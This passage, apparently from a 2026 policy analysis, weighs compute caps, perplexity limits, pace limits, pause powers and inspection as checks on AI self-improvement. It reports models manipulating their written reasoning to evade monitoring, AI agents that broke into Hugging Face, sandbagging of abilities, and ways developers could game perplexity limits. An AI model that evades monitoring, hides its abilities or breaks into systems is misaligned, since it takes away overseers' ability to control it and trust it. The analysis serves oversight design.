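Developers would also have to report any model that used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations or ran faster than 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. They could start with quarterly estimates, but eventually each output would carry cryptographic proof of the computing behind it.

The chips could enforce much of this. Many phones already have hardware that blocks unapproved system software and makes a stolen phone useless to the thief. A *metered licence* would use similar hardware. A regulator might send a chip a signed permission for 10<sup>21</sup> operations, about a month's work for an H100 at 35 percent of its peak speed. The chip would count down and stop at zero unless a new permission arrived. A chip could also hold a list of other chips it may exchange data with, which would limit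 how many could train a model together. Aguirre thinks today's chips already have the hardware for a first version. Only the few companies that make advanced AI chips would have to cooperate.

But a meter counts operations without measuring what they achieve. Suppose governments adopted the 10<sup>27</sup> cap today and left it unchanged for three years. The table uses two of the estimates for annual gains in training efficiency, threefold and tenfold.

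| | Now | After three years at 3× a year | After three years at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 10<sup>27</sup> operations could do, in today's operations | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Cap that would cancel the efficiency gain | 10<sup>27</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| H100s that could reach that cap in 90 days | 370,000 | 14,000 | 370 |

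To keep the cap equally strict, governments would have to lower it by a factor of 27 or 1,000. If the cap fell to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, anyone with a few hundred chips could exceed it, so inspectors would have to watch universities and small companies as well as a few large ones. Governments would also have to know how fast efficiency was rising. If they cut the cap threefold a year while efficiency rose tenfold, the largest legal training run would still gain 37-fold in effective compute over three years. If they cut it tenfold a year while efficiency rose threefold, the largest legal run would end up with less than 3 percent of the effective compute originally allowed. A treaty would need a quick procedure for changing the cap, because negotiating each cut separately could take longer than the efficiency gain it was meant to offset.

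The cap would also be loose at first, since most Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of the permitted operations to train.

A cap on the compute used to train each model doesn't limit how many experiments a company runs. If the largest training run could no longer grow but the stock of chips did, the company could run more experiments of that size. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests that a shortage of such experiments would prevent a software intelligence explosion. If that is right, capping the size of training runs could weaken a natural limit on AI self-improvement.

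Aguirre concedes that better algorithms may require lower caps or make the amount of computing largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need rules based on capability or risk. He wants caps mainly to gain time. Until governments set up full regulation, he would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

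A limit on capability would not need lowering after every gain in training efficiency, because it would apply to a model regardless of how much computing was used to train it. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of this kind for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Neither man said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

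They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing it out. The proposed limits might therefore have to become stricter before they could be relaxed.

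For a yardstick, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, following Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's figures a week earlier. To measure perplexity, a tester gives a pretrained model text it has never seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*n*).

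A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often quote the logarithm of perplexity instead, which is called the *pretraining loss*. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques use intelligence that models gain by learning to predict a huge body of text, and that progress in prediction is therefore the most important thing to track.

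Perplexity falls when pretraining becomes more efficient, so a limit on perplexity would cover gains that a cap on operations misses. But it would not cover anything done after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity although they are almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity would have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but hardly any of OpenAI's other progress until late 2025.

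Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and agreed that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, but saw three drawbacks to limiting pretraining loss. His main example, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), was that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability scale, against o3's 149. Such a limit would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

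Lorica (2026) describes a larger gap in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. If Anthropic's scale works like the Epoch Capabilities Index, those 22 points correspond to about a 30-fold increase in effective compute.

Kaplan also objects that companies under a limit could make a model's perplexity look worse while barely reducing its abilities. Kaplan expects they would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

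*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easily a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. A developer could also cheat more subtly, by training a model with a perplexity of 8 to give a probability of one in a trillion to certain tokens that make up 1 percent of the test text. The model's perplexity would rise to 10.3, although its other predictions would be as good as before. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model a little further to recover hidden abilities. But developers might have honest reasons for some changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

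If the leading companies' private models behave like the open ones Ivanov studied, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress, even if nobody cheated. The slowdown might be smaller, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to reach a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. They still support a limit, if a competent third party administers it, because it would slow progress somewhat and governments could add to it later.

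Perplexity also doesn't measure how much compute a finished model needs to run. A company whose best model had reached the limit could cut that compute to a tenth and use ten times as many copies for research. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that AI can't do would then slow research, but much less once few such tasks remained. A capability limit would therefore restrain the loop far more if it took effect before AI could do most AI research.

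Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last would reflect the effect of cheaper AI researchers, but it is the hardest to measure, as METR's wide range for Anthropic shows.

### Limits on pace and the power to pause

Chan, Pachocki and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Frontier models' scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen about 17 points a year. If regulators allowed each company 17 points a year, a company that gained 17 points in one month would have to wait eleven months before going further. Progress on the index could not exceed that yearly rate whatever the returns to research, so regulators would not need to estimate *r*.

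Enforcing a limit on the pace of progress would require tests that stay valid as models improve, and access to models that companies use only internally. Kaplan's figures include three Anthropic models, from August, September and November, that the company hasn't released and that a limit on released models wouldn't cover. The newest is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

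A limit on capability could also produce an *overhang*, in which companies keep discovering better methods but don't use them. Suppose a limit holds for a year while training becomes three to ten times as efficient and a company's chips increase 3.3-fold. When the limit ends, the company could almost immediately train a model with about 10 to 33 times the effective compute. A thief who stole the methods could use them before the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues point out that most ways of slowing AI have this problem, including moving compute away from research, because a company could later move it back. They argue that a delay is still worthwhile unless the later surge does more harm than the extra time does good, and that regulators can soften the surge by lifting a limit gradually. They would restrict research into better pretraining methods as well as the largest training runs.

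Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to set other conditions for continued development, such as strong monitoring of automated research. Companies might have to test and run some automated researchers on isolated networks, so that an agent like the ones that broke into Hugging Face could not reach the internet. Governments would also increase oversight of the data centres that run automated research and work with their operators on procedures for pausing particular research jobs.

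Pausing only the research would be much less disruptive than shutting down a data centre that also serves hospitals and banks. But Aguirre's metered licence couldn't do this alone, because a chip's meter can't distinguish an AI researcher's operations from a customer's. The company would have to run its research on separate chips, or the operator would need reliable records of what each job was for.

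Governments would need regular reports from companies to know when to use such powers. Chan and colleagues list four things to report: the share of research contributions that AI produces, the rate of efficiency gains, how research spending is divided among staff, experiments and AI researchers, and incidents involving internal systems. They find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify which figures to report. They also want governments to prepare before an explosion begins, because it would move faster than normal lawmaking.

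Such powers could themselves concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that under badly designed rules, a government could slow research at every company except one it favoured. If a pause lasted six months and the favoured company was progressing at ten times the old pace, it would make five years of progress at the old pace while its rivals made none. A government could less easily favour one company if it had to publish its criteria for a pause, apply the same numbers to every company and allow a quick appeal to a court. Officials might have good security reasons to keep the criteria secret, but secrecy would still make favouritism easier.

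### When self-improvement needs stronger safeguards

Strict rules for every use of AI in AI research would cover most of the programming that developers do. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson therefore separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations of AI systems call for stronger safeguards. Jackson works on this at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, supported by the Future of Life Institute, aims to develop guidance with AI companies and researchers, but reports that there is no agreement yet on what oversight should look like.

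The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as starting when AI research needs no human intervention. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol's work on its own running costs was ordinary automation, because OpenAI's staff set the goal and checked the results. The definition is clear, but safeguards triggered by it might come too late. A company could avoid meeting it by having one person approve each new model, even if AI did everything else and progress was ten times as fast. Safeguards could start earlier if they were triggered by how an AI system is set up, such as whether it can start large training runs or change the tests its successor must pass.

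The companies' safety frameworks set different thresholds for how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up, which METR thinks the company may already have reached. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" threshold for a model that helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. A model reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep that up for several months. A threefold speed-up, the top of METR's range for Anthropic, would be well past Anthropic's threshold but short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold.

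OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the "Critical" level until the company has specified safeguards that meet the critical standard. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines those safeguards, and notes that GPT-5.5's system card lists outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and the deliberate hiding of abilities, but none for self-improvement. OpenAI therefore judged itself whether its model had reached a threshold that could stop its business. The article proposes a more concrete line based on whether AI can produce a paper that the NeurIPS conference accepts, a task that takes a good researcher about two months.

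Google DeepMind put more emphasis on misuse. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes DeepMind's concern that people could use models that speed up AI progress to acquire or spread other powerful models unsafely. A framework focused on misuse may do less about a company that deliberately speeds up its own research.

Pachocki wants to turn such voluntary frameworks into safety requirements that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce. The companies would then have to agree on what they are measuring, and they currently do not.

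### What an outside party could check

An inspector can already use sales records to estimate how many chips a company could be using, and power meters to check whether they are running. If a data centre draws 140 megawatts and each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the centre can power at most 100,000 chips. Even at peak speed, those chips would perform only 7.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, so a 90-day training run confined to that centre could not have exceeded a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

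The inspector could also compare the company's list of jobs with its power use. If the declared jobs accounted for only 60 percent of the electricity, the company would need to explain the other 40 percent. This check would work best for detecting large omissions.

Neither check would reveal an efficiency gain. A training run that had become ten times as efficient could use the same chips and electricity as before. To measure the gain, an inspector would have to compare models trained with the old and new methods, or rely on the company's own experiments. Aguirre's signed training records could prove which code and data a company had used, but not how good they were. Companies also guard this knowledge closely, as METR found when Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

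An inspector who saw only chips and power couldn't tell agents doing research from agents serving customers, either. To tell them apart, the inspector would need to read the agents' instructions, trace where their work went and talk to staff. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside some AI companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and large banks. These auditors could judge both efficiency and purpose, though the public would still have to trust their conclusions.

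For now, governments could verify a cap on computing far more easily than a cap on self-improvement or on the pace of progress. But efficiency gains weaken a cap on computing more than they weaken the other two.

### The cost of holding back

Slower progress would delay benefits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI because it already speeds up scientific discovery, helps find treatments for diseases and strengthens defences against cyberattacks. Halving the pace for two years would delay later advances by a year, and some patients would die waiting for a drug. But a limit that only prevented acceleration would still allow the progress people can expect at the present rate. Companies could also keep using the models they already had, and much of the benefit of AI depends on hospitals, laboratories and businesses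 learning to use them.

Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI systems, since defenders may have to secure important computer systems before attackers get comparable models. He also says the best available models can already help with this, which is at least as good a reason to put more existing compute into defence as to train the next model. He does not think any company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

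The other objection is that developers who ignored a limit would overtake those who obeyed it. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies didn't, that lead would disappear in about 14 months, or in seven if the American companies stopped completely. Chinese progress might slow too, since some of it probably depends on learning from American models, but the lead would still shrink. A limit in one country can therefore delay progress only for a limited time unless other countries join.

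Aguirre accepts this. He thinks the United States and China would each have to decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and then agree on how to check each other's compliance. Metered licences could help, because countries that controlled the supply of chips could stop renewing the licences of anyone who broke the agreement. They would have less power over a country that made its own chips, which could leave the meters out.
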